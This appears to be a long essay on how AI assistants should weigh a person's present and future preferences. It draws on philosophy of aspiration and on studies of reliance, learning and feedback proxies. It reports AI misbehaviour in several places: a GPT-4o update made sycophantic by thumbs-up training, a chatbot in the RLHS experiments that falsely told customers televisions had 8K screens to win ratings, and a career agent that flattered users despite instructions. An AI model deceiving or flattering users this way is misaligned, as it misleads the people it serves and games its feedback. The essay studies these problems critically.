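One way to measure how much someone wants something is to ask what risks they would take for it. Suppose Ruth's worst possible outcome counts as 0 and her best as 10. If she is indifferent between the hospital job for certain and an 80% chance of the best outcome with a 20% chance of the worst, the hospital job is worth 8. But the 0 and 10 are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water. Her choices would fit a scale from 0 to 20 equally well, so we can't tell from them whether doubling her future self's numbers was a mistake.

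Pettigrew considers several ways to put the selves' preferences on one scale. The simplest is to give every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. But then a lemon ice cream would become more valuable to a man who kept imagining worse and worse tortures, just because the bottom of his scale had moved down. The economist John Harsanyi proposed imagining oneself in each person's place and comparing. This may be impossible for the choices that matter most. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues, for example, that people can't know in advance what it is like to be a parent.

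A third way is to look for things the person values equally before and after the change, such as chocolate ice cream. Pettigrew rejects this too, because the numbers apply to whole outcomes. A life with both chocolate ice cream and a police career becomes more valuable to someone who comes to love police work, even if their taste in ice cream stays the same.

He settles on comparing differences. Ruth might judge that the clinic's value to her will rise over the next ten years by the current difference in value between the hospital and the clinic. That difference is 8 − 4 = 4, so her future self would value the clinic at 4 + 4 = 8 on her present scale, and the 9 in the table was slightly too high. A second judgment of this kind, about the hospital, would fix the rest of her future self's scale.

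Pettigrew calls this reasonable to ask of people, and it is less demanding than reporting the absolute strength of a desire. But Ruth has to make the judgment before she has changed, and people tend to underestimate how much their preferences will change. If she waits until afterward, she has to rely on her memory of how much she used to want the hospital job.

### Selves that exist only if the person creates them

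Ruth expects to change in the same way whichever job she takes. Pettigrew's main example is harder because the choice affects what the person will value. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to like conformity more and will value the police job at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same.

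If her present self has weight w and her future self has weight 1 − w, the police job is worth 3w + 10(1 − w) and the conservation job is worth 5. She should therefore join the police if w is below 5/7, or about 0.71. Her future police self would give the conservation job only 1, but the calculation omits this number because that self won't exist if she chooses conservation. Pettigrew agrees with Bykvist that feelings about a life the person never led don't count.

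Ignoring regret can change the advice. Suppose the person in Bykvist's marriage example, who will regret either choice, would rate marriage at 5 and single life at 9 if they married, and marriage at 6 and single life at 4 if they stayed single. By Bykvist's standard they should marry, because they would rate married life at 5 while living it and single life at only 4. An assistant that tried to minimize regret would advise them to stay single, because they would then rate the life they missed 2 points above their own, instead of 4.

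When the options create different selves, the starting point of each scale matters as well as the size of its units. Adding 5 to all of Ruth's future values would raise both her totals equally and leave the ranking of her options unchanged. But Aneri's police self appears in only one of her totals. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the police job gets 4.4 and loses to conservation. Adding 5 to every value her police self holds would raise the job's total to 5.4, which is enough to beat conservation.

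More seriously, adding up preferences favors creating selves who are easy to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, imagines a man who could take a pill that replaces his desires. By assumption, the pill would make him more satisfied on every general measure without deceiving him. If he cares about the people and projects in his life now, he may still think he has good reason to refuse.

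Pettigrew makes a similar objection to scoring each moment by the preferences held at that moment, as real-time reward does. He says this makes it too easy to choose to change one's preferences, and asks what it would mean to value something if you would change your values in any way that got you more of what you then wanted. Judging moment by moment also gives bad advice to a writer who longs to have finished a novel but will stop caring once it is done, because she never has what she wants while she wants it. Pettigrew's sum avoids this because each self assigns a value to the whole life, so all the selves who worked on the novel count in favor of finishing it.

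But the sum can still go against what every self prefers, as real-time reward did in the example from Carroll and colleagues, where the ordinary and influenced selves both want the AI to do nothing. When each self scores all three steps together, the ordinary self gives being influenced 5 and the influenced self gives it 65. Doing nothing gets only the ordinary self's score of 15, because the influenced self would never exist. If the selves at each step have equal weight, the sum favors influence.

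Pettigrew allows the person to give more weight to their present self, or less to selves with very different values. In this example, the AI should leave the person alone if their first self has more than five-sixths of the weight. Giving the present self more weight makes changing someone harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. With a weight of 0.9 on her present self, Aneri should still join the police if her future self would value it at more than 23. An AI that was good at making people contented might well produce a future self who valued the change that highly.

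In a later paper, Pettigrew applies his account to nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. Paul and Cass Sunstein had pointed out that later approval is a poor test of a nudge that changes people's values. Pettigrew therefore bases his test on the combined values of all of a person's selves, so the earlier self's values also count. But a company that designs the nudge, predicts the new self's satisfaction and chooses how much weight each self gets could still make the nudge pass.

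### When patient and impatient people share a budget

Adding up preferences can also produce plans that nobody sticks to, even if the weights never change. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, considers different people who must share the same stream of consumption, such as a couple with one budget. It proves that if they discount the future differently, any method of combining their preferences will be time-inconsistent unless it lets one person decide everything or sometimes passes over a plan everyone prefers.

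Suppose one partner halves the value of a payoff for each year of delay, and the other multiplies it by 0.9. They can take a vacation worth 10 to each of them next year, or one worth 14 to each the year after. The impatient partner values these at 5 and 3.5, and the patient one at 9 and 11.34. The totals are 14 and 14.84, so they plan to wait. A year later, the impatient partner values them at 10 and 7, and the patient one at 10 and 12.6. The totals are now 20 and 19.6, so they go immediately. Each partner still prefers the same vacation as before, but the couple has reversed its plan, as someone with present bias would.

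Jackson and Yariv (2011), in an earlier version of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, showed that adding up the partners' values always produces present bias. In their laboratory experiment, three quarters of the people choosing for others showed this bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

The couple could stay consistent by using last year's totals forever. But in those totals, each year of delay halves the impatient partner's influence and reduces the patient partner's by only a tenth. After ten years, the impatient partner would have about 0.3% of the influence.

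This result doesn't directly cover Ruth, whose selves live at different times. It would apply to a single person only if they had several points of view at once, each with its own discount rate. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Time Preferences*, draw that conclusion for decision makers with several "personalities". For an assistant, the result applies most directly to a shared household account. If the household keeps changing its plans, the assistant shouldn't assume that anyone in it is weak-willed.

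### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard that needs neither weights nor a common scale. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become expects it to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the total score that the person in cognitive state θ expects to give the whole interaction. Each self compares only its own scores, so doubling all of one self's scores doesn't change the result. Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *ParetoUD*.

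Diana, who is tired and could use a push to exercise, is an example of what this allows. The figures for nudges below come from her original scores, and the reminders were added as an illustration.

| What the AI does once, compared with nothing | Tired Diana | Energized Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds her of a dentist appointment | +1 | +2 |
| Reminds her an hour late | +1 | +1 |
| Nudges her to exercise | −110 | +200 |

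Both reminders pass, and the AI should give the punctual one because it is better for energized Diana and no worse for tired Diana. The nudge fails because even a 1% chance of it would leave tired Diana 1.1 points worse off. If the AI could only nudge or do nothing, it would have to do nothing. Showing Bob conspiracy theories also fails, because his unchanged self objects as strongly as tired Diana does.

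Inaction always passes, because it is the baseline against which the AI compares each option. Energized Diana gives it −100 at every step, but she can't veto it. The standard therefore favors the status quo, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it may be too conservative. They add that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the AI at all. That seems right for a feed of conspiracy theories but much too strict for a personal trainer.

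The veto can also allow influence that a self objects to, because each self judges only the total effect. Since 110 reminders are worth 110 points to tired Diana, an AI could give her all of them plus one nudge and leave her exactly as well off as with no AI. Bob's AI could similarly offset a conspiracy video with enough useful weather reports. To prevent this, developers would have to apply the test to each kind of influence separately, but then inaction would more often be the only option.

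Counting fewer selves helps in some cases. Carroll and colleagues count every self that some policy could produce, so the more ways an AI can change people, the more selves have a veto. If it could turn Diana into someone who hates reminders, that self could block them, even if the AI didn't intend to create her. Developers could instead count only the selves that would arise under the proposed policy or under inaction. Diana would get her reminders, and the AI couldn't avoid a self's objection by preventing that self from existing.

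But this doesn't settle the central disagreements. Tired Diana already exists, so she still blocks the nudges, and the unchanged Bob still blocks the conspiracy theories. Developers could let the nudges through by ignoring tired Diana, but by the same rule they would have to ignore the unchanged Bob. They could let the AI impose small losses on one self for large gains to another, but they would again need a common scale to judge which losses are small.

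A veto can even block a change the person asked for. The woman who wants to learn to love opera still finds every hour of it dull. If her scores record only how much she likes what she hears, her present self will veto the lessons she requested.

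## How can an assistant serve the person someone is trying to become?

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word *aspiration* for trying to acquire a value that one does not yet fully have or understand. For example, a woman who wants to love opera can't say what she will hear in it once she does, because if she could, she would already be most of the way to loving it.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, gives the example of Bill, who has never cared for classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect music to relax him or make him look sophisticated, and his efforts take time and money from things he already enjoys. He could say he is doing it because music is valuable in itself, but this would sound hollow because he can't yet appreciate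 that value.

Callard explains Bill's reason to go to class as *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a better reason he hopes to have later. She first set out this explanation in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) discusses her example of two music students. One wants only a good grade and would happily get it without learning to appreciate anything. The other also wants the grade, and may promise herself chocolate for listening a bit longer, but she would refuse a shortcut that taught her nothing about music. Callard says this student's reason has two "faces". The grade and the chocolate appeal to her as she is now, while the value of music would move the person she is trying to become.

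Katsafanas doubts that this calls for a special kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors and having a challenge, so he kept at it and came to love running itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and gained more as running got easier. An assistant can help Bill without settling this dispute, and the running example suggests starting with something he already likes. Wolfson (2024) complains in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's aspirants never seem to want to do the thing they are learning to value. If a single aria once moved the woman who finds opera dull, her assistant should probably start with that aria.

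### Ambition, second-order desires and plans

In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person pursues a success whose value they can already grasp, such as wealth or fame. A student who goes to medical school for a stable career is not aspiring in her sense, even if their values change along the way. An ambitious person can tell an assistant what success would be and recognize a good shortcut to it, but Bill can't do either with much confidence.

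Bill also wants to want music, which is a second-order desire. But a pill that made him enjoy every symphony would satisfy that desire without teaching him to hear what is good in one. A general wish to acquire new preferences wouldn't explain his choice of music either. Callard points out that such a wish would be as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child.

Anyone can check whether Bill has done the things on his plan, but he could attend every class, listen to 300 pieces and still not care about music. He could also drop the class after a month and come to care about it anyway, because a friend took him to hear a string quartet.

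### Neither a customer nor a child

Callard describes three ways to think about college students: as customers, as children or as aspirants. These also apply well to people who use assistants. A customer already knows what they want. A child depends on adults who know what the lessons are for. An aspirant needs help but has to do the learning and decide what it means for their life.

An assistant that served only Bill's present tastes would treat him as a customer and play what he already likes. One that aimed for his later approval would treat him more like a child, choosing a result for him and steering him there. He might also approve of many different results. If it played him film scores until he loved them, he would probably be glad and might never learn what he had missed in the quartets.

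Callard remembers that her best teacher listened intently to her answers and often replied only, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, then find that she had more to say. The teacher neither told her what to become nor simply gave her what she had come for. An assistant could similarly ask Bill what he noticed in the slow movement before telling him what to listen for.

### Tonight's email

Suppose Tomás, an engineer from Chile, lives in Leeds. In January, he tells his assistant that he wants to write well in English, not just correctly. One of his colleagues writes emails that are both funny and firm, and he can't work out how she does it. Late one night in March, he asks the assistant to write to his landlord about a broken boiler.

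The assistant should write Tomás's email, because his apartment is cold, he is tired, and the landlord needs to understand him. But he sends about five emails a week in English, or roughly 250 a year. Leaving one to the assistant saves him 20 minutes and takes away 1/250 of a year's practice. Each request is reasonable, yet if he makes it every time, he will have written no English emails himself by next January.

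It is therefore better to decide in advance which emails he will write himself. The assistant could have asked him in January. He might have chosen to draft emails to friends and colleagues and leave those to landlords and the tax office to the assistant. Tonight's request would then need no discussion. If they never agreed on this, the assistant can write the email and offer, in one line, to look at his own draft next time.

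Two days later, the boiler is still broken, and Tomás writes the reminder himself: "I want that you repair the boiler this week." The assistant can correct this to "I want you to repair the boiler this week." He already cares about grammar, so he sees why the correction is better, but he may not notice that the corrected sentence is blunt. "Could you get the boiler fixed this week?" is friendlier, and "We have now been without heating for six days" is firm without being an order.

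If the assistant returns only the best version, Tomás gets a good email but learns little about choosing the wording himself. It could instead show him all three correct sentences, explain how each might sound to a landlord, and ask which one he means. This would take a few minutes, but he would be practicing the kind of choice he admires in his colleague's emails.

Tomás can't yet judge the assistant's taste, though. If it prefers bland, polite English, he may learn to write that way. Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants all have people they can take as models, and Tomás has his colleague as a model. He could show the assistant some of her emails, if she doesn't mind, and compare its advice with how she writes.

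### Has he given up?

By June, Tomás is asking the assistant to write everything, even birthday messages. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason notes that becoming someone new can include "fits and starts". Two weeks without practice is therefore weak evidence that Tomás has given up.

His reasons are better evidence. "I'm exhausted this month" suggests a lapse, while "I've stopped caring how my English sounds" suggests that he has changed his mind, especially if he says it when he isn't rushing to finish an email. What he does when nothing depends on it also matters. If he still reads English novels for pleasure and grumbles that the assistant's messages don't sound like him, he probably still cares. If he has practiced seriously for five months, he knows much more about what he is giving up than someone who quits after two days.

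The assistant can ask Tomás, but it shouldn't keep asking. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from a randomized trial of a four-day program in which people reflected on their careers. Some participants talked with an AI agent based on GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. The form presented each decision once, but the agent asked again when people hesitated. Those it pressed most ended with the most doubt, though they may already have been unsure. Still, the assistant loses little by asking Tomás once, at a calm moment, and accepting "I don't know" as an answer.

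Giving up an aspiration may be the right decision. Callard began a doctorate in classics, worked through thousands of pages of translation, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She had begun to see the value of that life when she left it for philosophy. She warns that aspirants risk ending up "empty-handed", and Wolfson adds that the value they seek may turn out to be an illusion. An assistant can't rule this out in advance, but it can suggest small ways to test the aspiration, such as buying one cheap opera ticket before a season subscription.

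Some people also take up an aspiration for status or under pressure. Perhaps Tomás wants polished English because his manager once mocked his writing. Callard treats people who change under peer pressure as hard cases, and thinks the test is whether they are responding to what they themselves see as a reason. The assistant could ask Tomás whether he would still want to write well if nobody at work ever read his English. If he says no, he may have an ambition rather than an aspiration, in which case the assistant might serve him well by writing his work emails.

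Tomás may also stop for a bad reason, or for none. Callard says it would be "both false and offensive" to claim to know better than her students what a happy life is for them. An assistant has even less standing to make that claim to a grown engineer. When Tomás asked for help with his writing in January, he didn't ask the assistant to refuse him later, so it shouldn't treat his request as a self-binding instruction.

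### Do assistants help people learn?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The table shows the results on those three problems, excluding participants who failed basic checks.

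| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm, because its exclusion rule removed more weak students from the group without AI than from the group with it. The second fixed this and found a smaller gap in solving and no statistically significant difference in skipping. The 61% of people with AI who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. These groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so something else about them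 may explain the difference.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the test came immediately afterward, and pay didn't depend on right answers. The participants had signed up for a paid task, and none of them had asked for help getting better at fractions. Someone like Tomás might try harder once the help is gone, or he might suffer more because he relies on the assistant every day.

Longer trials have tested tutors that withhold answers. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students GPT-4 for math practice and found that, once it was taken away, they did worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of full solutions reduced the harm. In a trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), Harvard physics students learned more from an AI tutor that revealed one step at a time than from an active-learning class. The trial didn't compare this tutor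 with an AI that simply gave answers, so it doesn't show how much withholding them contributed.

Models don't usually behave like these tutors unless someone sets them up to. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations. Across all areas, the models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behavior in 53.1%. For learning and skill development, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%, the lowest of any area on both measures. Another language model did the scoring, and experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The benchmark doesn't measure how much people learn from the models. It also counts guiding a student toward their own solution as beneficial, which is reasonable for a student, but Tomás would soon tire of an assistant that tried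 to teach him something with every email.

Tomás could tell his assistant to push him, but that may not be enough. Nepal and colleagues found that the career agent praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter, and almost never challenged them, despite instructions to do so gently. It did follow rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones may do better. Even so, "don't show me a full draft until I've written three sentences" is probably a safer instruction than "be a demanding teacher", and Tomás can easily see whether the assistant follows it.

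### Advice from a simulated future self

If someone can't yet appreciate something they want to value, such as music, perhaps an AI could let them talk to a future self who does. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that plays the user at age 60. Users aged 18 to 30 described their lives and hopes, and a language model used these to write the future self's memories. Someone who hoped to teach biology might talk to a retired biology teacher who remembered helping a struggling student pass. In an experiment with 344 people, those who talked to their future selves became less anxious and felt more connected to the person they would be, compared with people who only filled in surveys. They showed no significant gain in agency, optimism or attention to future consequences.

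The chatbot builds this future self from what the user can describe today, which seriously limits its use to an aspirant. A simulated older Bill could say he loves quartets, and even give good reasons from music criticism, but he couldn't report what Bill himself would find in them. Bill may also never become someone who loves quartets.

Such characters may still influence decisions. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 young adults about a choice they were facing, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked with a version of themselves, 30 years older, who had taken one of the paths. Of those who met only the self from their first option, 18.4% switched to that option, compared with 8.1% of a control group who thought the decision over in their usual way. Of those who met only the self from their second option,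 15.4% switched to it, compared with 5.3% of the control group. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance.

Another group met both of these selves and a third, who had followed a path the AI suggested, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. In this group, 20% chose the new path, while 2.7% of the control group chose something outside their original two options. Nobody had suggested a third option to the control group, so a one-line suggestion might have worked as well as the avatar. On average, meeting the avatars didn't reduce people's inner conflict about the decision or increase their sense of agency any more than ordinary thinking did.

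The researchers designed every simulated life to turn out well, so that users could picture the best realistic version of each path. But someone who met only one of these selves would hear a one-sided case in their own voice. Aspirants are especially vulnerable to this because they are unsure of the value they are pursuing. Tomás would learn more from a few real people who learned to write well in a second language, including one who regrets the time it took.

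### What Meta promises

In Meta's July 2025 statement *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg promised an AI that would help you "grow to become the person you aspire to be". It would know people deeply, understand their goals and help achieve them. Such an AI suits ambition better than aspiration, because an aspirant like Tomás doesn't fully understand his own goal yet.

Zuckerberg was more specific in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026. He says everyone will have an agent that works around the clock on their relationships, health, career and hobbies, freeing up time for what they enjoy, and a patient tutor that can teach them new languages. The agent would write Tomás's email, while the tutor would ask him for a draft. Zuckerberg says people should decide what matters in their own lives, which leaves the choice to Tomás, but he doesn't explain how the AI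 would know which kind of help Tomás wants at 10:40 at night.

One of Zuckerberg's examples is an agent that plans recipes for him and his daughter, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions while they bake. *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the MIT researcher Sherry Turkle's objection that this would "delegate things that other people savor". Turkle's point applies to aspirants too, though they may not know yet which parts they would savor. Tomás might happily hand over the search for the right word, not knowing that this is the part his colleague enjoys most.

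Osmonbekov also notes that Meta's core business is advertising. A company that earns money from people's attention has a reason to keep Tomás coming back, and he would need its assistant less if he learned to write. To show that its tutor works, Meta could test how well users write without it after a year.

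## How do deployed assistants estimate what people would endorse, and how well does it work?

Developers release new models every few months, so they can't wait to test how well people write after a year with an assistant. Instead, they train and adjust models using *proxies*, quicker measures that stand in for what users would approve of after thinking it over. The proxies differ in when people are consulted, and some don't involve consulting people at all.

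### What Anthropic aims for

Anthropic has made reflective endorsement an explicit aim in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The document accepts a user's reliance on Claude if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it, but the case is different if the person has said they want to become a better programmer.

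Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing without being paternalistic, but they give no formula for doing so. Suppose Hannah, who manages a hotel's front desk, asks Claude to write the yearly reviews of her eleven staff. Her immediate desire is to have the reviews finished tonight, and her final goal is presumably that her staff learn how they are doing. How she does her job is up to her. A free evening would be good for her, but so might learning to tell someone that they are often late. Claude could write all eleven reviews or first ask Hannah what she thinks of each person, and either response would fit this guidance.

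That is deliberate, because Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and accepts that this makes Claude's behavior harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic also warns that its models may not live up to the constitution, which it expects to keep revising. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells models to consider what users might think on reflection, but forbids them to treat that forecast as the user's decision. Neither company can look up what Hannah would endorse, so both need evidence of it.

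### Ratings on the spot

The easiest evidence to collect is a thumbs up or down right after an answer. It records the judgment of the present self, who has read the answer but hasn't used it yet. If Hannah approves of the reviews at eleven at night, her rating reflects how they read and how relieved she is to be finished. She hasn't yet had to explain to anyone in person what "needs to take more ownership" means.

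In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and down, and later concluded that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs.

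Immediate ratings are still useful for things Hannah can judge at once, such as whether a review is too long or has the wrong name in it. These ratings are a poor guide to anything that depends on what happens next.

### Ratings after the outcome

Hannah could give a better-informed rating after her review meetings. But developers can't wait for the outcome of every conversation, and it would be unethical to give people bad advice just to see how they rate it later. The *RLHS* experiments therefore simulated the outcomes. In the main setting, a chatbot advised customers who were choosing among three products, such as televisions. Only the chatbot could see the full table of features, so the customers had to ask it. A larger language model played the customers and rated the chatbot. Each set of ratings contained 10,000 comparisons for training.

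The researchers also scored each purchase. Buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $400 would score 0.8.

As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but their average purchase score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with an 8K screen, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three available had one when none did. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the purchase told the customer the truth. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and the purchase score. It also left users better off in simulations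 of restaurant recommendations and course advice, and in an online study with real people.

This can work even if the simulator makes mistakes. The chatbot can lead a customer to expect a wonderful television, but its promises don't affect what the simulator shows in the box, so exaggerating no longer earns the chatbot a higher rating.

Hindsight corrects mistaken forecasts, but the method takes the person's preferences as fixed. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man who was happy with an ordinary screen that he needs 8K, and he buys the cheapest 8K television. He is satisfied that evening and a month later. If the purchase is judged by his new requirement, it scores a perfect 1. The man with the crime digest could rate it highly in hindsight for the same reason.

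With real users, a developer also has to detect when the outcome has occurred. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser extension waits for a related event before asking for a second rating. The event doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, and advice against doing something may leave no trace. If an assistant talks a couple out of a trip they can't afford, no booking confirmation arrives, so the extension never asks them for the second rating.

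The extension also has to monitor people's browsing and email to time its questions. It stores the browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission before sharing any of it, but many people would still refuse to install it. A developer could then get delayed ratings only from people who are unusually relaxed about privacy.

### Has the person changed their mind, or just their answer?

A difference between someone's first and second ratings may not mean anything. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports how often people's answers changed within two weeks. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, such as their time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants,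 the researchers analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On the repeated pairs, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Slower answers were also less stable, even after allowing for how difficult each choice was for the participant. A developer therefore can't assume that a slow answer is someone's settled view.

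Asking someone the same question twice in one sitting helps to separate a change in their view from random variation in their answers. Suppose a woman chooses the patient with children nine times out of ten, and her view isn't changing. Any two of her answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If her answers a week apart also differ about 18% of the time, they show no sign of a change. If they differ 30% of the time, and she has answered enough questions to rule out chance, her view has probably changed.

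Even then, the developer doesn't know whether to follow the new view. Some participants relied on fewer of the eight facts as the sessions went on. They may have decided that a patient's weight shouldn't matter, or just grown tired of reading about it.

The same doubt applies to the delayed ratings that the browser extension collected. To measure how much the event changed them, the researchers would also have to ask some people again when no event had occurred.

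### Asking about ideals

Developers can also ask people what they would ideally choose. Poruz Khambatta and colleagues (2023) built recommenders that targeted either a person's actual preferences or their ideal ones. In an experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off and thought their time was better spent. These people were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to say they would use it again, which might persuade a company to accept the lost clicks.

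Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between clicks and stated preferences on Twitter. They compared the posts its engagement-based algorithm picked for users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Users didn't prefer the algorithm's political posts to the chronological ones. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have favored posts that agreed with users' existing views.

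People may also describe the ideals they think they ought to have. Someone who tells a survey that they want more documentaries may be glad to be recommended something else on Friday night. But Khambatta and colleagues asked people how they felt after getting the recommendations, and their answers suggest that the stated ideals were at least partly sincere.

Asking an assistant's users how much help they would ideally want is harder, because the answer depends on the task. Hannah might want to write the two difficult reviews herself and hand over the nine easy ones. Her answer to a general question about how much help she wants wouldn't show this.

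General surveys have mostly covered people's hopes and fears. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. The same person often expressed both hope and alarm. One lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them alone. The interview shows why it matters to this lawyer whether an assistant reviews the next contract, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should. ThePrint notes that the participants were all active Claude users and that the interviewer asked about their positive visions first.

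### Standing instructions

Some users of ChatGPT and Claude save instructions for how the assistant should treat them in later conversations. Hannah could write, "When I ask for feedback on my staff, ask me for my own view first." This is much better evidence of what she would endorse than her thumbs up, because she has said what she wants and when.

A standing instruction records what the user wanted when they wrote it, which may have been two years ago in a more hopeful mood. It may not cover the case that comes up, such as a review due in ten minutes. Many people never write any instructions, so a developer who relied on them would still need a default for everyone else.

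Hannah could answer in a few seconds if asked every few months whether her instruction still holds, but she might click "keep" without thinking.

### Showing people their own use

People can't reflect on a habit they don't know they have. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people ask AI for a verdict on a personal question instead of help thinking about it. For example, "Does this text mean that she is upset?" is a request for a verdict, whereas someone who asks for a few ways to read the text keeps the judgment for themselves. The paper also counts requests for decisions and for ready-made personal messages as requests for verdicts.

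In one part of the study, 52 Americans uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which held 140,834 messages from as far back as December 2022. Before seeing an analysis of their messages, they said which kinds of help they asked for most. Only 12 correctly identified their most frequent kind. As a group, they ranked asking AI to make a decision third, but it was the most frequent.

A language model sorted the messages and agreed with each of two human experts on a little over 70% of a test sample. Some of the mismatch could therefore come from the sorting or from people understanding the categories differently. But 51 of the 52 participants accepted the analysis as accurate.

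They had mixed views about how much they used AI. Twenty-five thought they used it about the right amount, 23 thought they used it more than they wanted, and four wanted to use it more. When asked what they would change, 19 said they would seek fewer verdicts. Nobody checked whether those who planned to change did so.

The wording may have influenced the participants. The tool labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". The researchers chose plain language and avoided suggesting any harms, but few people would be proud to see the first label on two thirds of their personal questions. The participants were also unusual. Of the 932 people who started the first survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished.

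One participant said they asked AI to decide things when they were under stress, but preferred to work things out for themselves once life calmed down. When they read the analysis in a calm period, they are judging what they did under stress. They can see the whole pattern better by then, but may have forgotten how hard it was to decide anything at the time.

The chatbot itself may also contribute to this pattern. Cheng and colleagues analyzed a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot. Requests for verdicts made up about 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but because assignment was random, the chatbots may have caused them. If a user dislikes how often they ask for verdicts, the developer may need to change the chatbot as well as inform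 the user.

In July 2026, Anthropic began offering its own version of this, a dashboard that tracks people's habits with Claude and asks whether they want to use it less (Mehrotra, *Claude Reflect is here*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Дзеркало звичок* (2026), the dashboard also asks users what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude would do it faster. Users can also set quiet hours and reminders to take a break.

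That question is about a specific kind of reliance, and it comes when the user isn't in the middle of a task. Hannah might answer that she wants to be the one who tells people how they are doing. But InternetUA also reports that Anthropic doesn't use the dashboard's data for other purposes. This protects her privacy, though it may mean Claude would write all eleven reviews the next time she asked. The dashboard also suggests more efficient ways to use Claude, such as grouping related work in one project, which would make it harder for her to switch to a competitor.

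### A wellbeing survey of Claude users

Anthropic has also studied whether people who use Claude are doing well. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), it surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their usage. Participants rated their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves. How much people used Claude had almost no relation to these ratings, according to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026).

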